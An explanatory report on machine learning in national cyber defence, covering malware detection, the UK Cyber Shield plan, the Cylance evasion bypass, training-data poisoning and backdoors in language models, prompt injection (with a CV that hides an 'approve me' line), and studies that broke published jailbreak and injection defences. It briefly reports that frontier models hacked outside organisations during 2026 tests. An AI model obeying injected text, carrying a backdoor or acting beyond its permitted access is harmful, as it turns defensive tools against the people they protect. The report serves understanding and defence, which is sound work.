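# Managing persistent machine learning flaws in national cyber defence: technical safeguards, norms, transparency and crisis communication

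## How states use machine learning to defend critical networks

National cyber defence is the protection of government, military and critical civilian networks by a state or under its direction. The civilian networks support energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance, and many belong to private companies. Much of the threat comes from other states. In the year to May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) managed more than 200 incidents that affected the country's critical infrastructure and the organisations supporting it. The NCSC's chief executive said around 75% of them had a suspected link to a state, according to the defence think tank RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

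Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. By 2021, defenders had used it for some key security tasks for nearly 20 years (Musser and Garriott, *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*), and most people with an email account rely on it daily to sort spam and scan attachments. It also has weaknesses, some of which come from the way it learns. In January 2021 Wyatt Hoffman, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that such weaknesses could push states to break into each other's networks earlier and more often, and could make crises harder to control. How much this concern applies depends partly on what states use machine learning for and how much they let it do on its own.

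An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer or network. Cyber espionage is an intrusion meant to collect information, and it usually leaves the systems running as before. A cyber attack, in the strict sense, disrupts, damages or alters systems or data, for instance by shutting down a power company's control computers. Newspapers and agencies often call all three "attacks". The distinction between espionage and attack matters to states because they have long tolerated a good deal of spying on one another, but it is hard to draw during an incident because a spy and a saboteur may get in by the same route.

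### A malware detector, from training to alarm

Suppose a ministry wants to stop malicious software, or malware, before it runs on staff computers. An engineer collects a large set of files and labels each one as harmless or malicious. A program then turns each file into a list of numbers describing its size, how random its contents look, and which operating system functions it calls. The engineer runs these lists through a formula whose adjustable values, called parameters, start out more or less arbitrary. An algorithm repeatedly compares the formula's output with the labels and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the two closer. This process is called training, and the formula with its final parameters is the model. It is a classifier because it assigns each new input to a class, in this case "harmless" or "malicious".

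The model gives each file a score, say between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the ministry's software blocks a file. The detector can flag a harmless file (a false positive) or let malware through (a false negative). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Even an accurate malware detector can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare next to ordinary activity. Suppose a ministry's computers handle a million files a day, of which 100 are malware, and the detector catches 99% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. It will stop 99 malicious files and miss one, but it will also flag 9,999 harmless files, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% reduces false alarms to about 100 a day, but about half of all alarms are still false. A defender may therefore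 care more about a small change in the false positive rate than about a large change in the share of malware caught.

Engineers estimate these rates on labelled files that they held back from training. The estimates hold only while new files resemble the test files, and malware writers work hard to make theirs different. The model relies on statistical patterns learned from its examples and has no definition of harm, so retraining it on one missed file does not remove the weakness the way a patch fixes an ordinary software bug.

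Supervised learning trains an algorithm on labelled examples, while unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Musser and Garriott explain that supervised learning matches new activity to the profile of past attacks, whereas unsupervised learning can detect an attack because it is unusual. Unsupervised learning can therefore catch new kinds of attack, but it can also flag harmless activity, such as an accountant logging in at midnight during budget week.

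Newer tools use large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and program code. The most capable are called frontier models. A developer can turn a model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a code scanner or a command line, giving it a goal and letting it choose its own steps. "Agentic" defence uses such agents.

### Three defensive jobs

*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI can help defenders harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and respond to them automatically. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, worked on it with the NCSC.

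Detection is the oldest of these uses. The malware detector described above classifies files, while other models monitor behaviour, such as traffic between machines, logins, or an employee's account suddenly copying thousands of documents. The main reason to automate detection is the volume of events. Musser and Garriott note that in some industries the number of events that might signal an attack had grown from several hundred to several million a day, far more than any staff could read. Attackers also often go unnoticed for months after they get in. A model that filters out clearly harmless events and ranks the rest lets analysts spend their time on the most suspicious ones.

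Hardening means finding and repairing vulnerabilities before an attacker uses them. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as logging in without a password. Conventional scanners look for known patterns in one piece of code at a time. Frontier models can follow a vulnerability from one service into another and relate the code to what the service is supposed to do, according to the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, whose trials Infosecurity Magazine described in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. A person or an automated tool must then write the fix, check that it works, and install it without breaking the service.

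The third job, response, begins once a defender believes an intrusion is under way. Software can cut an infected computer off from the network, disable a stolen account, block traffic to a particular address or reroute connections around a damaged segment. Spam is easy to handle automatically because a wrongly filtered message stays in a folder. For many other threats, Musser and Garriott point out, the right response is far from clear, and shutting down machines can seriously disrupt the organisation the defender is trying to protect. A false positive that takes an analyst five minutes to check during detection could take a hospital's booking system offline if the response is automatic. The risk of such disruption is one plausible reason for the NCSC's view, in its blog post *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, who can usually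 tolerate crashing the machine they are working on.

### What is in use in 2026, and what is still a plan

In the uses Hoffman described in 2021, a model did one task, typically detection, and a person decided what to do about its output. Musser and Garriott found much the same five months later at the same research centre, writing that until recently almost all applications had been in detection, with spam, intrusions and malware getting the most attention. They expected incremental gains rather than a transformation of the industry unless further breakthroughs came.

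Breakthroughs came fairly soon in finding vulnerabilities, one of the three jobs. An early public sign was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems in August 2025 found 54 planted flaws, repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real ones. The results are striking, but a contest repair has to pass the organisers' tests, which is easier than keeping a live tax system running.

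By spring 2026, Anthropic, a US developer, had withheld its Claude Mythos model from public release after it found thousands of vulnerabilities in common software. The UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said human experts and automatic tools had missed some of them for more than two decades, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*. British officials then tried frontier models on their own code. In weekly hackathons across nine departments, teams produced 407 findings, some critical, for about £13,000 in model usage fees. Departments fixed every critical and high-risk weakness that they judged exploitable.

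A larger pilot, Project Dromos, later found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, and the government put a further £24 million into AI-powered defence, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* (December 2026). A spokesperson said departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

These counts show that the tools find real problems cheaply, but not what share of the problems they found. The hackathon total also included weaknesses that departments already knew about and had contained by other means. The organisers found that models did best as tightly limited components inside a structured process, and that agents generated candidate findings faster than people could check them. The human role has therefore shifted from searching to checking, which is now the bottleneck. In October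 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan credited a central vulnerability-monitoring service with helping to cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight, one of the clearest improvements in repair times that the government has reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, which covers his speech, does not indicate that the service relies on AI.

The UK's Cyber Shield, the most ambitious official plan in this field with a published outline, is a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response", according to the NCSC's annual review for 2026. Jarvis announced the idea in April. In May, Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said it should be running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. Under the design the NCSC set out in July, paired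 AI agents would work on critical networks, with "red" agents probing for weaknesses and "blue" agents defending in real time. The organisations that own the networks would control the agents. The NCSC argues that defenders need this speed because attackers with AI can already do weeks of reconnaissance in minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

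Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, listed six functions that the shield needs, which Computer Weekly set out in *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*:

- agents reliable and explainable enough for users to trust them with significant changes in real time;
- a secure way for agents to cooperate, whether they act for the country or for a single organisation;
- automated discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities;
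- a means of sharing what one organisation learns with the others;
- automated scanning of important internet addresses, to see how exposed the UK is as a whole;
- rapid mitigation at national scale, such as blocking known malicious domains.

These defensive uses are at different stages of development. According to The Record, automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC conceded that some functions need significant progress in research. Blocking a domain that is already on a list needs no machine learning, while letting an agent change a water company's network in real time needs reliability that nobody has yet demonstrated. Several frontier models hacked outside organisations during tests in 2026, and Narayan announced in an October speech that the NCSC, AISI and the culture department would work on ways to contain such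 incidents.

Practitioners gave the plan a cautious welcome. Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio doubted that organisations with ageing systems and slow patching could operate at machine speed. Michael Jepson, who heads penetration testing (authorised break-ins to find weaknesses) at the firm CybaVerse, said that attackers often get in through failures of process or configuration that an AI agent would not flag. The NCSC's own review partly supports him. Most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and tricking people, according to the summary by the trade association techUK in *NCSC Annual Review*. Better models help more with known vulnerabilities than with the other two.

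Elsewhere the official picture is patchier. The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, provides for a network of national and cross-border centres that use AI and data analysis to detect threats and share warnings. This is closer to the detection work of 2021 than to autonomous agents. In the United States, people outside government as well as inside it have argued for going further. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI could transform American defences if government and industry coordinate and act quickly. It also cites assessments that China either already has models comparable to the newest American ones or will have them in slightly less than a year. Those assessments do not show how far Chinese agencies have built such models into the defence of their own networks.

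### Who runs the defence, and whose models they use

Several bodies share the work of defending a country's networks. In the UK, the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, leads on defence by giving advice, managing serious incidents and warning organisations about suspicious activity. The National Cyber Force, a separate body, carries out operations against hostile states, terrorists and criminals. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps protect civilian federal networks and advises infrastructure companies, while the military's Cyber Command defends military networks and conducts operations abroad.

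Infrastructure operators do most of the daily work of defence. A power company owns its network, decides what to install on it and bears the consequences when a tool goes wrong. An agency can advise the company and a regulator can set standards, but neither normally runs the network. The Cyber Shield keeps this arrangement, at least on paper. techUK reported in November that the NCSC will supply the core platform and data, and that industry will build the defensive tools.

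Private vendors supply much of the machine learning that states use to defend critical networks, because training a good malware detector takes many examples of attacks and a single ministry sees few. A security company with millions of customers may find a new piece of malware at a bank on Monday, retrain its model, and protect the ministry by Tuesday. The ministry gets a far better detector than it could train alone. But it has probably never seen the training data, which comes mostly from networks unlike its own, and the vendor keeps the model's parameters secret and updates them on its own schedule.

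Only a few companies can build frontier models, so states have even fewer suppliers to choose from. Jarvis said in April 2026 that the UK would not secure the central pillars of the state simply by buying off-the-shelf products. But a guest commentary for RUSI said that, in the short term, adopting AI will largely mean using frontier AI firms' tools for many organisations, especially those without highly classified or extremely sensitive code. So far, governments are using these tools too. One of the British hackathon teams built its scanning process on Anthropic's Claude.

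## What makes a machine learning flaw persistent

A persistent flaw is a weakness that follows from how a machine learning system draws inferences from data, so fixing one instance leaves others open. The ministry's malware detector has one, because an attacker who discovers a pattern it relies on can imitate that pattern. The engineers can retrain the model until the imitation fails, but the attacker can then look for another pattern.

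*Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which most of the wolves stand in snow and most of the huskies do not. The model relies on snow because it is the easiest clue, so adding a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky may make the model label it a wolf. This flaw arises without any coding mistake, because the model predicts from correlations, as its developers intended, and snow was a good clue in the training photographs. Developers struggle to spot such shortcuts beforehand because people often cannot perceive the patterns a model uses and there are far too many possible inputs to test.

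### Bugs, bad settings and drift

An ordinary software bug is a mistake in the instructions. Suppose a login page lets anyone in when the password is longer than 256 characters. A programmer finds the code that fails to check the length and corrects it, and the patch fixes the flaw for everyone who installs it. Other bugs remain, and new code adds more, but a good repair permanently removes the bug it targets.

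In a misconfiguration, the software works as written but somebody has set it up badly. The ministry might have configured its detector to skip a shared folder, or set the blocking threshold so high that obvious malware gets through. An administrator can correct the setting without changing the model.

Concept drift happens when the data a model encounters comes to differ from the data it was trained on. For example, a ministry might buy a new payroll system whose harmless files look unlike anything its malware detector has seen. Drift can occur without an attacker, and retraining on recent files usually restores the detector's accuracy for a while. In cyber defence, however, drift is hard to separate from persistent flaws. Attackers cause much of the drift by changing their tools, and Hoffman (2021) warns in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* that updating a system to keep up with them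 may leave it vulnerable to a new deception.

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, tried to pin the difference down in 2020. Its notes usually name a product and its vendor. This one named neither, and described "a vulnerability in the algorithm". It concerns neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple adjustable formulas. The argument runs as follows:

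- Let x be the list of numbers describing an input, y its correct label, and f(θ, x) the output of a model with parameters θ. A loss function L measures how far the output is from the label.
- Training looks for the θ that makes L(f(θ, x), y) as small as possible on average over the data.
- Finding the best θ for a neural network usually takes too much computation. Developers therefore adjust the parameters in small steps, a method called gradient descent, and settle for values that are good enough.
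- An attacker can then take an input x that the model labels correctly and find an input x′, which differs from x by less than some small amount ε, that the model labels as something else.

Training controls the average error, which can be tiny while the model is badly wrong at particular points close to the data. An attacker needs only one of those points. In the cases CERT knew of, an attack took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time, and generally less with more access to the model. CERT's note covers only neural networks trained by gradient descent. The limit ε means something different for files than for photographs. A doctored photograph has to look unchanged to a person, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so a malware writer can change a great deal as long as the program still runs.

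### Evasion: the Cylance case

Evasion means shaping an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. A well-known case in cyber defence involves Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as harmless or malicious. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, announced that they could fool it consistently. They had worked out from publicly accessible information that the model gave heavy weight to certain strings and was strongly biased in favour of one particular game. Appending some of these strings to a malicious file changed the verdict without affecting how the malware worked. SecurityWeek reported that in many cases the score moved from −900 (clearly malicious) to 900 (harmless).

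Hoffman puts the bypass's success rate at 84% of 384 malicious files. The researchers wrote "close to 90%", as quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, and Cylance measured 50% in its internal tests. Even 50% is a very bad result for an antivirus product, because an attacker who fails with one file can try another.

Cylance disputed the researchers' description of the trick as a "universal bypass" and said it had fixed the flaw. It released a patch on 21 July, three days after learning of the problem. Cylance added checks against tampering, strengthened the model to detect when a few features outweighed all the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center accepted that the patch should stop the published strings and make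 similar tricks harder to find. But it did not expect an easy solution, because the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough ways to evade the model.

The bypass and the quick repair are well documented, but the claim that other bypasses remained is expert opinion. CERT's analysts inferred it from neural networks that researchers had deceived in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made deception equally easy. They also noted that Cylance had made some uncommon design choices to make the product recognise trusted software. Some of the blame therefore belongs to the company's engineering.

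### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later performs badly. In the simplest case, an attacker adds malware labelled "harmless" to the training set, and the detector gets worse overall. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during development, that only a chosen signal triggers. Hoffman describes a 2020 experiment by Giorgio Severi and colleagues, who used a particular set of file features as the signal, or "watermark". After they tampered with 1% of the training data, the model passed malicious files carrying the watermark as harmless 97% of the time. The 97% applies only to files with the watermark, which would make such a backdoor useful to an attacker and hard for a defender to notice.

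Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of a model's training data. If so, the biggest models would be the hardest to poison, because large language models learn from hundreds of billions of words or more, and even one per cent of that is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

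The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text of the 13-billion-parameter models. The pattern held in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker's task therefore seems to stay about the same size while the amount of data a developer has to check keeps growing.

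However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test anything as complicated as an agent that misbehaves only on a particular kind of network. They also did not show that a backdoor planted this early would survive the further training that developers give a model before release. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

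A single backdoor is easier to remove than the weakness that allows it, because a developer who knows about the backdoor can discard the model and train a new one on clean data. The weakness remains because models learn whatever patterns their data contain, including planted ones, and ordinary testing can miss behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present.

### Prompt injection

Newer tools built on language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text placed in the material it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether each CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. David C wrote the post in December 2025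 because he had noticed many security professionals treating prompt injection as a familiar problem with a known fix.

SQL injection is a familiar problem. For nearly 30 years, attackers have typed commands in SQL, a language for controlling databases, into ordinary web forms, and badly written websites have passed them to the database, which ran them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the website fixes the command and sends the visitor's text separately as data. The database will not run that text as a command, whatever the visitor types. This works because databases process commands and data differently.

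A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's CV as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Researchers have trained models to prioritise the developer's instructions, marked untrusted text with special labels, and built detectors for suspicious wording. According to David C, all of these defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. He advises reducing the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and considering not using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

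Defensive agents are especially exposed to prompt injection because they routinely read text written by attackers, such as suspicious emails and code left behind by intruders. A recruitment tool, by comparison, only occasionally processes a malicious CV. If a defensive agent can also disable accounts or disconnect machines from the network, a successful injection could cause it to use those powers against the organisation it protects.

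### Twenty-five broken defences

Researchers have tried hard to repair these weaknesses, with poor results so far. In 2017 two prominent specialists, Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, compared the defences of the time to "a game of whack-a-mole". In February 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences against evasion that researchers had presented at leading conferences, and defeated them all. Hoffman stresses that the inventors had taken care to test these defences against attackers who adapted to them, but the tests were too weak to find the holes. Tramèr's group also found that no single attack would have beaten all 13, so it had to tailor its approach to each defence.

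Five years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users talk a model into something its developer has forbidden. Most had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through. The researchers used automated methods that try an attack, score the result and improve the next attempt, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

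| Type of defence | How it should work | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Added text reminds the model of its task or marks what it should trust | Above 95% against all three defences |
| Training on known attacks | The model learns to resist examples of past attacks | 96% to 100% against the three defences |
| Separate detector | Another model screens what goes in or comes out | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
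| Hidden check | A secret test reveals whether injected text has changed the model's behaviour | 76% against one, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked; the other failed in every case |

The researchers caution against comparing the defences with one another too closely, because they tested each on its own benchmark. Comparing old and new results for the same defence is more informative. One model trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but 96% of attacks that adapted to it. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time.

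The last row of the table shows the effect of what specialists call box knowledge, which is what an attacker knows about a model's design, parameters, training data and methods. The attackers already succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the check worked, and 95% of the time when they knew.

Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with a great deal of computing power and many attempts, and in some tests the attacker could see the detector's confidence score after each try. They tested whether a defence could be beaten but did not measure how much effort that would take. An intruder has a much harder job if the ministry blocks their address after the tenth suspicious message. The researchers consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. But many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag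 many harmless ones. False alarms are already a heavy burden on defenders.

### Accuracy against robustness

Robustness is a model's ability to keep performing when conditions change or someone tries to deceive it. Developers can often improve it, most commonly through adversarial training, which adds deceptive examples with their correct labels to the training set. In 2020, the CERT Coordination Center called this the only well-tested defence, but warned that it made attacks harder without ruling them out. Adversarial training also tends to make the model worse at its main task, because the clues an attacker can exploit are usually useful ones. For example, a classifier that is prevented from using snow as a clue will make more mistakes when identifying wolves.

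Hoffman compares two imaginary self-driving cars, one that crashes once in a million miles and one that crashes once in a hundred thousand but is harder to fool. If hardly anyone is trying to fool cars, the buyer should take the first. In cyber defence, adversaries routinely use deception, so the choice is between protection against different kinds of attack. Carlos Novo and Ricardo Morla found this trade-off in 2020 with a model that detected malware communicating with its controllers. Adversarial training made the model better at detecting disguised traffic but less accurate on undisguised traffic.

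Suppose, using invented figures, that the ministry can buy either of two detectors. The accurate one catches 99% of ordinary malware but only 10% of malware disguised to fool a model. The hardened one catches 95% of ordinary malware and 80% of disguised malware. If a share q of all incoming malware is disguised, the accurate detector catches 99(1 − q) + 10q of every hundred malware files, and the hardened one catches 95(1 − q) + 80q. The hardened detector therefore catches more malware overall when q is above 4/74, or about 5.4%.

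A vendor whose customers are mostly shops and dentists may find that one malware file in a hundred is disguised. That vendor would be right to sell the accurate detector, which would catch about 98 files in a hundred against 95 for the hardened one. A ministry targeted by a foreign intelligence service may see far more disguised malware. If the share is 20%, the accurate detector catches 81 files in a hundred and the hardened one catches 92. Hoffman raises this concern about governments that rely on commercial products, because a vendor that tunes its model to threats on unrelated networks also unintentionally decides how well the model protects the state. Counting files understates the problem, because one undetected piece of spyware may harm a ministry more than a dozen infections with common malware.

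The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be avoidable. Researchers have observed it in many settings, and some have argued that the two may be fundamentally at odds, but when Hoffman wrote, others were already developing versions of adversarial training that lose less accuracy. Hoffman also pointed out that only a tiny fraction of the research on robustness concerned cybersecurity. A buyer would have to measure how much accuracy a given detector gives up for robustness.

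### Five hundred tries

An attacker who can keep trying will probably get past a good detector, even without any special trick. Sven Krasser, chief scientist at the security company CrowdStrike, illustrated this with a detector that stops 99% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the attacker has about a 99.3% chance of getting through at least once. The attacker reaches an even chance after only 69 tries. A detector that stops 99.99% of attempts would cut the attacker's chance over 500 tries to about 5%, but it would have to miss only one-hundredth as many attempts.

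The calculation applies to any imperfect defence, including a human guard. It assumes that the attempts are independent and that the defender does nothing in the meantime, which may not be true of real attacks. If the attacker tried 500 slight variations on one file, they would not count as 500 independent attempts, because a detector that catches one will probably catch the others. On average, 495 of the 500 attempts would also set off an alarm, and a competent security team should react well before the last one.

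Persistent flaws help the attacker with both difficulties. An attacker who can buy the product can make the failed attempts in private, against a copy, and send the ministry only the file that worked. A discovered pattern is also far more useful than a single file that happens to work. Once Skylight's researchers had their list of strings, they could use it on file after file with a good chance of success each time.

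### Will the flaws last?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments, which leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. A researcher trying to fool an image classifier can change any pixel, but someone disguising malware has to keep the program working, and the changes that get it past a detector may break it. An intruder then has to complete several more steps without another tool noticing. Hoffman, citing a 2021 talk by the researcher Sadia Afroz, reports that experimental attacks on malware classifiers rarely amounted to a real threat, because the altered malware stopped working or another detection method caught it. Vendors were therefore fairly unconcerned about such attacks as long as their models played limited roles alongside other tools.

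This objection should be taken seriously, although it rests on one talk. The Cylance method is an exception, since it left the malware intact and worked on several common malware families. The vendors' confidence also depended on the models' limited roles, which programmes like the Cyber Shield are meant to expand. Evidence is mixed on whether one successful deception works against many products. A group led by Luca Demetrio produced altered malware that evaded several commercial antivirus systems, while a group led by Wei Song found commercial systems harder to fool in this way.

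A more hopeful argument is that the field is young. In 2020 the security technologist Bruce Schneier compared machine learning security to cryptography in the 1990s, when attacks were easy and new defences were broken soon after publication. Encryption has since become one of the strongest parts of computer security. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both the 2020 and the 2025 studies of broken defences, compared the field to cryptography in the 1920s in a 2019 talk, because researchers did not yet have the right ways to measure progress.

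The disagreement depends partly on whether anyone can define success. Cryptographers can state exactly what a secure cipher must withstand, usually any attacker with less than a certain amount of computing power, and then reason about whether it does. Nobody has an equivalent definition for a malware detector. The same remote-control program may be a help-desk tool in one office and a spy's tool in another, so the file alone cannot show whether it is harmful. Without a definition, researchers must rely on testing, and as Nasr and colleagues point out, a test that fails to break a defence does not prove it sound.

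Richard Colbaugh and Kristin Glass also argued that adaptation itself creates weaknesses. They called systems that evolve alongside an adversary "robust yet fragile" because they become good at handling the threats they meet often but develop hidden ways of failing against new ones. Similarly, software agents trained in simulated games become expert at beating their regular opponent but can still fail against a new one. Paired attacking and defending agents, like those in the Cyber Shield design, could have the same problem if the defenders learn mainly from the attackers they train with. In 2021, Hoffman thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about any of this. The 2025 results make persistence look more likely for language models, but they do not cover malware detectors.

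Developers can already block some kinds of evasion permanently. In a monotonic classifier, a feature of a file can raise the file's suspicion score but never lower it. An attacker gains nothing by adding harmless-looking material to malware, so the method used against Cylance cannot work, although other methods might. Microsoft had built three such models into its antivirus service by 2019. They resisted this kind of disguise, but their overall detection rate was significantly lower than an unconstrained model's, and Microsoft ran them alongside other defences.

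## How a technical flaw could lead to conflict between states

A flaw in a defensive model is useful only to an attacker who knows about it or has planted it. In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, Hoffman argues that this gives states new reasons to break into each other's networks, and that the suspicion this causes could help start a war. His argument has four steps:

1. Attackers need to know a model well to deceive it reliably, so they intrude early, perhaps while developers are still training it.
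2. Defenders cannot make a model robust to every deception, so they intrude into their opponents' networks to learn which deceptions to expect.
3. A state that discovers either kind of intrusion cannot easily tell it from preparation for an attack, and may respond with intrusions of its own.
4. These exchanges intensify competition in peacetime and give leaders more reasons to strike early in a crisis.

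Hoffman calls the forecast "necessarily speculative" and a possible worst case. It rests on two assumptions that he admits are debatable. One is that machine learning could deliver sophisticated, automated defence at scale, at least for leading powers such as China and the United States. The other is that existing research on attacking models will continue to apply to the main methods in use. He explores what would follow if both held but does not estimate how likely that is.

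The assumption about attacks looks stronger for language models in late 2026 than it did in 2021, because Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested. The assumption about automated defence is still mostly a forecast. The UK's Cyber Shield is meant to do roughly what Hoffman had in mind, but it is years from operation.

### Why an attacker would intrude early

How hard it is to deceive a model depends largely on how much the attacker knows about it. An attacker with a full copy can practise on it in private. Without a copy, the attacker has to build a substitute model, fool that, and hope the same deception works on the real one. It often does when both models were trained for the same task, but the odds depend on how closely the substitute resembles the target, which the attacker may have no way to check.

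Criminals can tolerate that uncertainty more easily than military planners can. Suppose that a file that fools the substitute has a 60% chance of fooling any real model (an invented figure). A gang that sends the file to a thousand companies can expect to fool about 600 of their detectors. A state that wants to disable a rival's air defence computers in the first hour of a war may get only one attempt, with a 40% chance of failing and alerting the rival. Stealing the rival's model beforehand would remove much of that risk.

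Hoffman gives several reasons why a state might have to break in to get this knowledge. The model guarding a military network may not be on sale, and repeatedly probing it from outside could alert its owners. Some defences, such as systems that rearrange a network to confuse intruders, can be observed only from inside the network. Developers may also learn to stop deployed models from leaking useful information, which could make the training environment the best place to steal the data or the model.

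An attacker who gets that far can plant a flaw instead of looking for one. Many developers adapt existing models, so a backdoor in the original can pass into later models, including some finished on well-guarded networks. The attacker has to plant the backdoor before the model goes into service. A state that might want to get past a rival's defences in 2032 may therefore have to act in 2027, when it has no quarrel with the rival serious enough to justify the risk.

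However, many attackers will not need to deceive a model. Hoffman acknowledges that they tend to take the easiest route, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. The NCSC's 2026 review of how most attacks succeed suggests that this usually works.

The model is harder to avoid on the networks that would matter most in a war. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) rates emails that trick people into installing malware as cheap and low-risk, but useless against air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet and are common in critical infrastructure. Reaching those networks may take a tampered component or an agent on site. An intruder with a stolen password still has to move around without triggering a model that monitors behaviour. Hoffman's claim about attackers therefore applies to a small number of well-defended networks,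 and he himself limits it to top-tier operations.

### Why a defender would intrude too

A state has to protect its networks against particular rivals as well as against malicious software in general. Engineers can train a model on only a small share of the deceptions an attacker might use, so knowing what a specific rival has prepared makes the choice far easier. Hoffman describes three ways to use that knowledge:

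- **Training and testing.** Engineers can harden the model against the methods the rival is likely to use. Old examples lose value as tactics change, so they need a steady supply of new ones.
- **Ordinary countermeasures.** Defenders can repair the software vulnerability that the rival plans to exploit, or write a signature, which is a pattern that identifies a known piece of malware. Sending a signature to many networks is simpler than retraining the model on each of them, which matters when an attack seems imminent.
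- **Learning from others.** A deception that works against one country's model may work against another's, so a state can benefit from watching attacks on third countries.

Getting this information may mean breaking into the rival's own network, or into a third party's network that the rival is using.

Defenders can also learn about attackers' tools in less intrusive ways. They can set up decoy systems that lure attackers into revealing their tools, and they can draw on commercial vendors, which see a wider range of attacks. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has uploaded samples of foreign malware to VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share such files. These methods work best for tools already in use. A weapon that a rival is saving for a war will probably not turn up in a decoy, so governments have the strongest incentive to intrude when they are looking for the attacks that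 worry them most.

The information also goes out of date. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that his organisation's cyber capabilities rarely lasted six months, according to Borghard and Lonergan. If rivals' tools age as quickly, a defender who depends on intrusion will have to break in repeatedly or maintain permanent access.

### When protection looks like preparation for attack

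In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis called it "doubly dangerous" when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell an offensive measure from a defensive one. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyberspace has both problems and three more: many states and private groups take part, they constantly use their tools in secret instead of keeping them in reserve, and the networks are so complex that even experts struggle to predict an operation's effects.

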